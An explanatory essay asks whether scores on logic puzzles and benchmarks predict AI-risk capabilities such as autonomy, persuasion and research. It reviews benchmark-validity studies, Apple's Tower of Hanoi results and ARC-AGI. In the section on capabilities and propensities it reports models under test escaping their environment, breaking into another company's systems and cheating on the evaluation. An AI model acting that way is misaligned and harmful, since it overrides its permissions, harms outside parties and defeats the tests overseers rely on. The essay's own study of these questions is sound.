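# Is formal logical reasoning a good proxy for the capabilities that matter for AI risk?

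## What formal logical reasoning is, and which capabilities matter for AI risk

Formal logical reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true, using rules that depend on the form of the statements and not on their subject. Mathematicians use it in proofs, and logic puzzles require it. Researchers also use it to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving them theorems to prove and puzzles to solve. To compare models, they collect these tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

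Many people treat scores on logic tests as evidence about AI risk. Some see a model fail a simple puzzle and conclude that warnings about dangerous AI are overblown, while others see a model solve a run of problems and conclude that the danger is close. Both groups assume that skill at logic goes along with the abilities that could make an AI system harmful. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as logic and partly on which abilities they mean.

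### Deduction, induction and abduction

In a deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI research, gives this example: all apples are red, this fruit is an apple, so this fruit is red. The first premise is false, since some apples are green, but the inference is still valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were.

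Induction draws a conclusion that observed frequencies make likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. The conclusion could be false, because she may belong to the other 4 per cent. Abduction infers whatever would best explain some facts. If Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and someone has now seen them jogging together, they have presumably made up. That conclusion loses its support if they turn out to be former business partners with money matters to settle. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added.

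Scientific work mixes these forms. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had predicted from Newton's theory of gravitation and the assumption that there were no further planets. They could deduce that at least one of their premises was false, but not which one. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an unseen eighth planet as the best explanation, and astronomers soon discovered Neptune. Doctors reason similarly from symptoms to diseases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think trust in other people's word also rests on abduction, because the best explanation for an assertion is normally that the speaker sincerely and responsibly believes it. If they are right, a liar succeeds by leading the victim to a false abductive conclusion, and the victim's skill at deduction has little effect on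 whether the lie works.

Writers on AI often use "logical reasoning" for this whole family. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* adds analogy as a fourth member, while another survey, *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), leaves it out. A "logical reasoning" score may therefore cover more than deduction, and a model that is good at one kind of reasoning may not be good at the others. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on abductive and deductive tasks and found them generally worse at abduction. Those tasks were stylised syllogisms, so the result is weak evidence of how well the same models would diagnose a patient or a broken machine. It is still a reason to use "formal" only for deduction.

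### A puzzle, worked through

On an island, every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A visitor meets two inhabitants, A and B. A says, "B is a knave." B says, "We are both knights." The visitor can check each of the four possible combinations.

| A | B | "B is a knave", spoken by A | "We are both knights", spoken by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false, but knights never lie: impossible | true: possible |
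| knight | knave | true: possible | false: possible |
| knave | knight | false: possible | false, but knights never lie: impossible |
| knave | knave | true, but knaves always lie: impossible | false: possible |

Only the second row is consistent, so A is a knight and B is a knave. A quicker method is to suppose that B is a knight. Then B's statement is true, so A is also a knight. But then A's statement is true, so B is a knave, which is a contradiction. B must therefore be a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight.

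Let *a* stand for "A is a knight" and *b* for "B is a knight". The puzzle then becomes two formulas, *a* ↔ ¬*b* and *b* ↔ (*a* ∧ *b*), where ↔ means "has the same truth value as", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A program can solve these formulas without any information about knights, knaves or the island.

This example is both formal logic and a puzzle, but the two categories only partly overlap. Puzzle-style reasoning means solving short, self-contained problems with a checkable answer, and some of these require induction. In the early versions of ARC-AGI, a series of AI tests, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, has to guess the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. The solver can't deduce the rule from the examples, because many rules would fit them.

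Mathematics overlaps with logic in a similar way. A finished proof is a chain of deductions that a computer can check. To find one, mathematicians guess at patterns, borrow ideas from distant fields and decide which questions deserve the effort. A model that produces new proofs has therefore shown more than the ability to follow rules of inference, which may be all that checking proofs requires.

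### What risk assessors look for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a useful guide to the capabilities that worry people who assess AI risk. Independent experts wrote it, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later.

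In the Code's final chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list fourteen model capabilities as potential sources of large-scale harm:

1. attacking computer systems
2. helping someone acquire chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or comparable weapons
3. causing serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights
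4. manipulating, persuading or deceiving
5. operating autonomously
6. learning new tasks adaptively
7. planning, forecasting or strategising over long horizons
8. reasoning about itself, including whether someone is evaluating it
9. evading human oversight
10. replicating or improving itself, or modifying the environment it runs in
11. automating AI research and development
12. processing several kinds of data, such as text, images and audio
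13. using tools, including ordinary computer software
14. controlling physical systems

Logical reasoning is not on the list. The closest entry is long-horizon planning, which surely uses deduction, though a planner also has to forecast how the world and other people will respond. The absence alone is little evidence that logic doesn't matter for AI risk, because Samwald and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive, and logic could contribute to half of the entries without being listed separately.

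AI developers keep shorter lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that company policies set thresholds for capabilities such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and keeps long-range autonomy in a separate category for further study. Assessors agree on many of these risks but not all. For example, persuasion is not among OpenAI's tracked categories, whereas the EU's experts make harmful manipulation one of their four specified systemic risks.

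Autonomous action, persuasion and research recur in these lists or underlie other items in them, and they differ enough from one another to make a fair test of logic as a proxy. Autonomous action means pursuing a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human guidance. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or deceptive. Samwald and colleagues worry most about personalised influence over many turns of conversation, which the target may not notice. Research means producing new knowledge or methods, from choosing a question to running experiments and interpreting the results. The Code singles out research on AI itself, which could speed up the development of every other capability. Direct measurements of these abilities are scarcer than puzzle scores, and *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that the public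 benchmarks it audited did not cover some of the Code's capabilities at all.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. The paper offers materials for measuring 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. The Code lists ten, including lawlessness, power-seeking and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

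The two call for different mathematics. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, often model the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task and *a* the steepness of the curve. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only inside a band:

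P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)),

where *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper edges of the band. Their example is a choice between a sure $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent goes for the $500 and a timid one for the $10, and both lose out, though both may be perfectly able to do the sum. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used capabilities and propensities together, they predicted models' behaviour better than with either alone.

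Under their framework, a model with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is also less likely to succeed at persuasion. A logic score measures only capability, and even a perfect forecast of what a model could do would not predict what it will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. This gap matters less when a malicious user supplies the intention. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an obedient model can be dangerous and a disobedient one harmless. It also describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models being tested for hacking skill broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in took great skill, but it also took a tendency to cheat, which a test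 of skill alone would not have measured.

### Proxies, and two inferences from logic scores

A proxy is a measure used in place of another quantity that is harder to measure. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because operations are easy to count and a model's potential for harm can't be measured directly. A proxy that is sound when adopted can become unreliable later. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a warning from the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter that this threshold may soon stop identifying the most capable models. A handful of models had crossed it when the Act passed, and some estimates put the number at hundreds within a few years.

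A proxy can also track one step towards an outcome and miss the rest. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage procedure. That trial tested models from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better. Judging the tested models by written protocols would still have overestimated how much they helped in the laboratory.

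People can use logic scores as a proxy for danger in two ways. They might infer that a model is safe because it fails at logic, which assumes that logical skill is necessary for doing serious harm. Or they might infer that a model is dangerous because it excels at logic, which assumes that logical skill is sufficient, meaning that any model with it also has the dangerous abilities. These assumptions are independent, so someone can consistently accept one inference and reject the other.

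The Code itself allows a cautious inference similar to the first. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an accepted one, and skip the usual independent external testing, if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. But Samwald and colleagues also require that the company foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

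### The SAT solver and the swindler

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Given the two formulas from the island, it would immediately return *a* true and *b* false. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) applied a SAT solver to a question that had been open for decades, which was whether the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*².

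The translation into logic gives each number a variable that is true if the number goes into the first part and false if it goes into the second. For every Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the formula requires that the three variables be neither all true nor all false. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that the numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The number of ways to divide 7,825 numbers is more than two thousand digits long, too many to try one by one. Heule and colleagues' solver ruled them all out in about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

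Excelling at deduction is clearly not enough to make a system dangerous. No human can match a SAT solver at deduction, yet the solver could not persuade anyone to hand over money. Engineers do apply SAT solvers to planning problems, but a person first has to write the possible actions and the goal as a formula. The solver does not form goals or observe the world.

A swindler who has stolen from many people by reading them well and inventing plausible stories on the spot may do very badly on a test of syllogisms. If so, doing well on a logic test is not necessary for being dangerous, at least when the danger depends on gaining other people's trust.

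Both cases can be disputed. The swindler has to keep a dozen lies consistent, which takes some deduction even if it never shows on a written test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display, and a failed test shows only a lack of performance. Unlike the SAT solver, which does one thing, a language model has learned from a vast range of human writing and may pick up deduction, planning and persuasion together. Still, nothing in the definition of formal logical reasoning links it to autonomous action, persuasion or research, so any link has to come from how particular systems acquire their abilities.

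How well a logic score predicts an AI model's other abilities is therefore an empirical question, and a matter of degree. Psychologists call this a test's predictive validity. A test can have it even when there is no direct link between what it measures and what it predicts. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading skill quite well because both increase with age, but within a single class it predicts almost nothing. Logic scores could similarly rise along with every other ability from one generation of models to the next, yet fail to predict how those abilities differ between two models released in the same month.

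## How much weight AI evaluations give to logic and puzzles

Many AI benchmarks are meant to measure reasoning, but only some of those test formal logic. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts reviewed 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. In about 82 of these (18.5 per cent), the benchmark was meant to measure reasoning. Another 8.1 per cent dealt with alignment, broadly whether a model behaves as people want, and 5.7 per cent with writing code.

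Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. About 41 per cent used at least some artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and answering questions about what the speakers believe. Convenience probably explains part of this. About 81 per cent of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking whether they exactly matched a stored answer. That method works for a puzzle with one right answer, but not for a negotiation or a research project, where someone has to judge the result.

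These figures are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The count stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it misses the newest agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools or in an environment. It also weights every benchmark equally, regardless of how widely it is used.

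### How much of "reasoning" is deduction

Bean and colleagues report reasoning as a single category, but the label is loose. According to *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the review, roughly half of benchmarks test abstract qualities such as reasoning without a clear, uncontested definition. One example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems whose creators attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and "logical reasoning". Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but they want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence about logical reasoning in general.

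*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) lists the stated aims of 14 benchmarks. Eight are described as measuring reasoning of some kind, but only three of those are specifically about logical reasoning. Three others are about the timing of events, one is about mathematics, and one is about reasoning in general. If the same proportion of reasoning benchmarks in the larger review tested logic, logic tests would make up about 7 per cent of all its benchmarks. Fourteen benchmarks are too few for a firm figure, but the share is clearly well below 18.5 per cent. In the definition of human-level AI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, deduction counts for only 2 per cent of the total.

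### Rating what each question demands

A benchmark's stated aim may not match what its questions require. To check this, Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating scales and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all of them. They released the work in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability.

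Zhou and colleagues rate questions on several scales, each running from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The logic scale measures how far a question requires applying rules or systematic steps to premises, and a separate scale covers induction and analogy. One of their examples involves five groups: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The test-taker has to work out what follows about A and E, and the correct answer is that nothing does. They suggest level 4 for logic and level 0 for understanding other minds. Their contrasting example is the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, the test-taker has to realise that she holds a false belief. For this test, they suggest level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

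The levels are only approximate. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, or one in a thousand at level 4. That figure can't be right for the Sally–Anne test, which most five-year-olds pass. Zhou and colleagues leave proper calibration to future work, so a 4 for logic may not be as hard as a 4 for natural science.

Two findings nevertheless support the ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with their consensus at an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 per cent of the time.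 The figure was 81 per cent for unfamiliar tasks and 75 per cent for new benchmarks. Predictions based on the model's average score would be right only half the time, because every question would get the same odds.

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to separate a model's ability from its score. They take the questions in which no other demand exceeds the one being measured, plot the success rate at each level, and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 per cent of the natural-science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If someone copied the hardest of those questions into the test 500 times, the score would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would not change.

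Puzzle scores can be distorted in the same way. If a model gets 95 per cent of simple additions right, it will pass a test that requires ten correct additions in a row only about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, of the time. The test looks much harder than a single addition, though no step requires more skill. Multiple-choice options can raise scores by rewarding guesses, and familiar questions can raise them by letting a model answer from memory.

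### Logic tests that demand more than logic

Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions average at least 2 on that scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that there are both easy and hard questions. The benchmark should also average below 2 on every ability it isn't meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

The ADeLe Team, the researchers behind the scales, later turned these results into validity scores. A benchmark's score is the number of abilities it both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number it claims to measure, measures, or both. Nine of 14 benchmarks scored zero, including all three that claim to test logical reasoning. The table compares those three with two mathematics benchmarks.

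| Benchmark | Claimed abilities that it measures | Other demands that it measures | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service examination | none | knowledge of applied and social sciences | 0% |
| LSAT (law-school admission test) | none | everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences | 0% |
| LiveBench's reasoning set | none | induction and abstraction, spotting relevant information | 0% |
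| Math | logic | unusual questions, knowing the limits of one's knowledge | 17% |
| Omni-Math (olympiad problems) | logic, induction and abstraction | attention, spotting relevant information | 33% |

A model could do badly on the civil-service examination because it lacks background knowledge, or do well on LiveBench's reasoning set partly because it is good at induction. Zhou and colleagues found similar problems in 20 other benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning.

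Oddly, the mathematics benchmarks qualify as measures of logic and the logic tests do not, partly because of the criterion. If every puzzle in a test needed level-3 logic, the average would be 3 but the spread would be zero, so the test would not qualify. This may be what happened to TruthQuest, a set of knights-and-knaves puzzles like the one about the island. It did not qualify as a measure of anything, even though GPT-4o solved only 43 per cent of it, so it was not too easy. A test that requires logic can still have a validity score of zero if it can't distinguish a little logical ability from a lot.

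The same model can also do well on one test of "reasoning" and badly on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.5 per cent of GSM8K correctly, 61.8 per cent of the olympiad set OlymMATH Easy, 59.1 per cent of the science test GPQA and 13.3 per cent of OlymMATH Hard. According to Zhou and colleagues, the creators of all four describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning. But a typical GSM8K question needs only level-1 logic, while OlymMATH Hard reaches level 4 or 5 on some scales. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy and far more scientific knowledge. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that people who say AI can reason and people who say it can't are both partly right, because they have tests of different difficulty in mind.

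### Few questions about other minds

Most of the 20 benchmarks require no understanding of other minds, which persuasion seems to need. According to charts from the ADeLe Team, logic was the highest or joint-highest demand in 3,286 of the 16,108 questions, or about a fifth. Understanding other minds was the highest or joint-highest in 343, or about 2 per cent.

The selection rules account for some of this gap. Zhou and colleagues accepted only questions with an objectively correct answer that a language model could check, and they excluded tasks with several valid answers. A test of whether a model can persuade a reluctant person would not have qualified. The imbalance therefore applies to text questions with checkable answers, and it is weak evidence of how often researchers study persuasion by other means.

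Even a question with a high social rating can depend on logic. Zhou and colleagues' supplement includes an example that both GPT-4o and the human raters placed at level 5 for understanding other minds. A celebrity is the subject of gossip. If she says nothing, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread faster and wider. The test-taker has to pick the statement that must be true if all this is true. One option is that she can't stop the gossip from damaging her reputation, which can be deduced because she either speaks or stays silent, and both lead to harm.

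Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, were better than other models at logic and at working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues were surprised to find that these models were also better at understanding other minds, and that even fairly small ones had this advantage. Training a model to reason may really improve its grasp of what people think, which would support logic as a proxy. But if other social questions resemble the one about the celebrity, better deduction alone could explain the result. Zhou and colleagues also advise caution because the social scale is based on so few questions.

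### Common benchmarks and the EU's list of dangers

Companies give maths and puzzles more prominence than the count of papers suggests. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google up to 2025 and listed 23 benchmarks that the companies commonly used. Six appeared in the reports of at least four companies. Of these, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard includes many logic puzzles. The other three test general knowledge, common sense and coding. Only OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on SecureBio's questions about biological risks.

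Prandi and colleagues measured how well six benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. They used language models to sort 194,955 questions under the Code's headings, after checking the method against 597 questions that people had labelled. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent with unreliable performance.

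| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects | 115,700 | 59.3% |
| BBQ | social bias | 58,492 | 30.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 10,962 | 5.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied difficult tasks, including logic puzzles | 6,511 | 3.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 2,500 | 1.3% |
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 790 | 0.4% |

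The choice of benchmarks made the complete absence of those three dangers likely. MMLU and BBQ supplied about 89 per cent of the questions, and neither was designed to detect a model that evades oversight. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they thought such tests had little direct relevance to safety. Yet coding is a large part of AI research, and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software, was on their list of commonly used benchmarks.

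The format of a test also limits what it can measure. Exam questions can't show whether a model can copy itself to another computer, which takes an agentic test, or whether it would help a novice in a laboratory, which takes a trial with people. Prandi and colleagues have shown that popular question-and-answer benchmarks are not enough to assess the EU's list of dangers. Their results don't show how well specialised risk tests cover that list. They also don't show that logic has displaced tests of dangerous capabilities, because nearly all the questions in this collection were about knowledge or bias.

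### A headline index and company thresholds

People who follow AI progress often look at a single index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch predicts a model's score on each benchmark with the curve that psychometricians use for single test questions, σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the model's general capability, while *a* and *b* describe a whole benchmark. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores of many models.

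As a result, logic has no fixed share of the index. If *P* is the expected score, the slope of the curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when models score 50 per cent. At 95 per cent the curve is about a fifth as steep, so the benchmark is little help in telling which of two strong models is better. A set of logic puzzles can therefore have a large effect on the index while models solve about half the puzzles, and very little effect once they solve nearly all of them.

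The choice of benchmarks still affects what the index measures. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet solved. It leaves out head-to-head rankings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. All the mathematics and software benchmarks count towards the general index, but some of the cybersecurity ones do not, even though hacking is on every major list of dangerous capabilities. The ADeLe Team notes that a related statistical analysis by Epoch in 2025 used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. It also objects that one number can't capture a model's varied strengths, and that the scale shifts as new models and benchmarks arrive. Epoch accepts that its values may shift slightly.

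The thresholds in the company safety policies that METR reviewed concern harmful things a model could do or help someone do. Google DeepMind came closest to a threshold for reasoning itself. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework included two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out how to achieve a goal. But these levels concerned whether a model could use such reasoning to undermine human control, so a perfect score on a set of syllogisms would not have been enough to reach them.

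## What success and failure on puzzles show about a model

A puzzle score is a useful proxy only if it measures reasoning. A model can fail a puzzle because the tester set it up badly, or pass because it saw a very similar one in training. Researchers have argued about both possibilities since June 2025, when a team at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed completely once simple puzzles grew past a certain size.

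### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. The best known is Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one.

To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need more than a million. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same.

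In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides on a one-row board. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also compared two of the models with versions that answer without writing out long intermediate steps. These versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

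Near the point of collapse, the models wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for many more. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to follow it, they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

The number of moves can't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk tower but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, even though three actors and their agents can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them. If so, the results partly reflect how familiar the model was with each puzzle.

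### An output limit and an impossible river

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote. The one decisive objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the longer solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a move in Tower of Hanoi takes about ten. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for much more than 12 disks. Some models stopped partway, with a remark that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several leading models nearly always wrote a correct one.

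Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version of their paper, but they had a good response to the objection about length. Solving the puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first wrong move at around the fortieth. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before they reached the token limit. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the standard solution is so well known that a model could reproduce it from memory.

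In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that no single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it got 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

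That feat is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat, which keeps every actor with their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings but almost no thought. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. It had little trouble with boats for two. The models Apple tested had failed in that setting with three pairs, so that failure isn't common to all reasoning models.

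### Letting models move the disks

In Apple's test, a model had to keep track of every disk in its own text. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated tower. The model made one move at a time and could see everything it had done so far. The simulator blocked illegal moves and returned the new position.

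The models collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the moves they had made there. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing out the full solution can rely on memorised solutions, and that unusual positions reveal this reliance. But they ran each test only once, with two models and one game, and the models in the simulator were not the reasoning versions.

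With a different set-up, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. They asked it for one move at a time, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other.

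If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

P = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If errors are independent, a model that gets one vote in a thousand wrong would get about one move in a billion wrong when each move needs a lead of three votes. About one in a thousand attempts at a million moves would then contain an error.

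Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, working out a strategy, from execution, carrying it out. Their system succeeded only at execution, since people had supplied the strategy and divided up the work. Still, it shows that the failures at eight disks were not a fixed limit on systems built from language models, because a weak model with software around it did what stronger models could not do alone.

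### ARC-AGI

Tower of Hanoi has a famous solution, so it is a poor test of whether a model can solve new problems. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test this. The first version consists of the coloured-grid puzzles, and the second keeps their format but combines several rules or steps. In the third, the solver plays an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it.

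| Version | Released | Typical human time | An early AI score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds per puzzle | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes per puzzle | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | a few minutes per game | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent when Chollet and colleagues tested it for *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

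*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes attempts to keep luck and prior knowledge out of its games. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Programs pressing buttons at random had to fail every level after the tutorial, even with a million moves. The score depends on how few actions the solver needs compared with people, which penalises trial and error. When the test launched in March 2026, human testers could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1 per cent.

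By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its position and plan moves. This looks much more like reasoning about something new than recalling an answer.

The scores still depended heavily on the test set-up. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score was 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Its adapted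 score was 30 points higher.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out help from software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, better memory between moves is a legitimate part of the system, which also means that much of the gap between 70 and 100 per cent comes from memory rather than reasoning.

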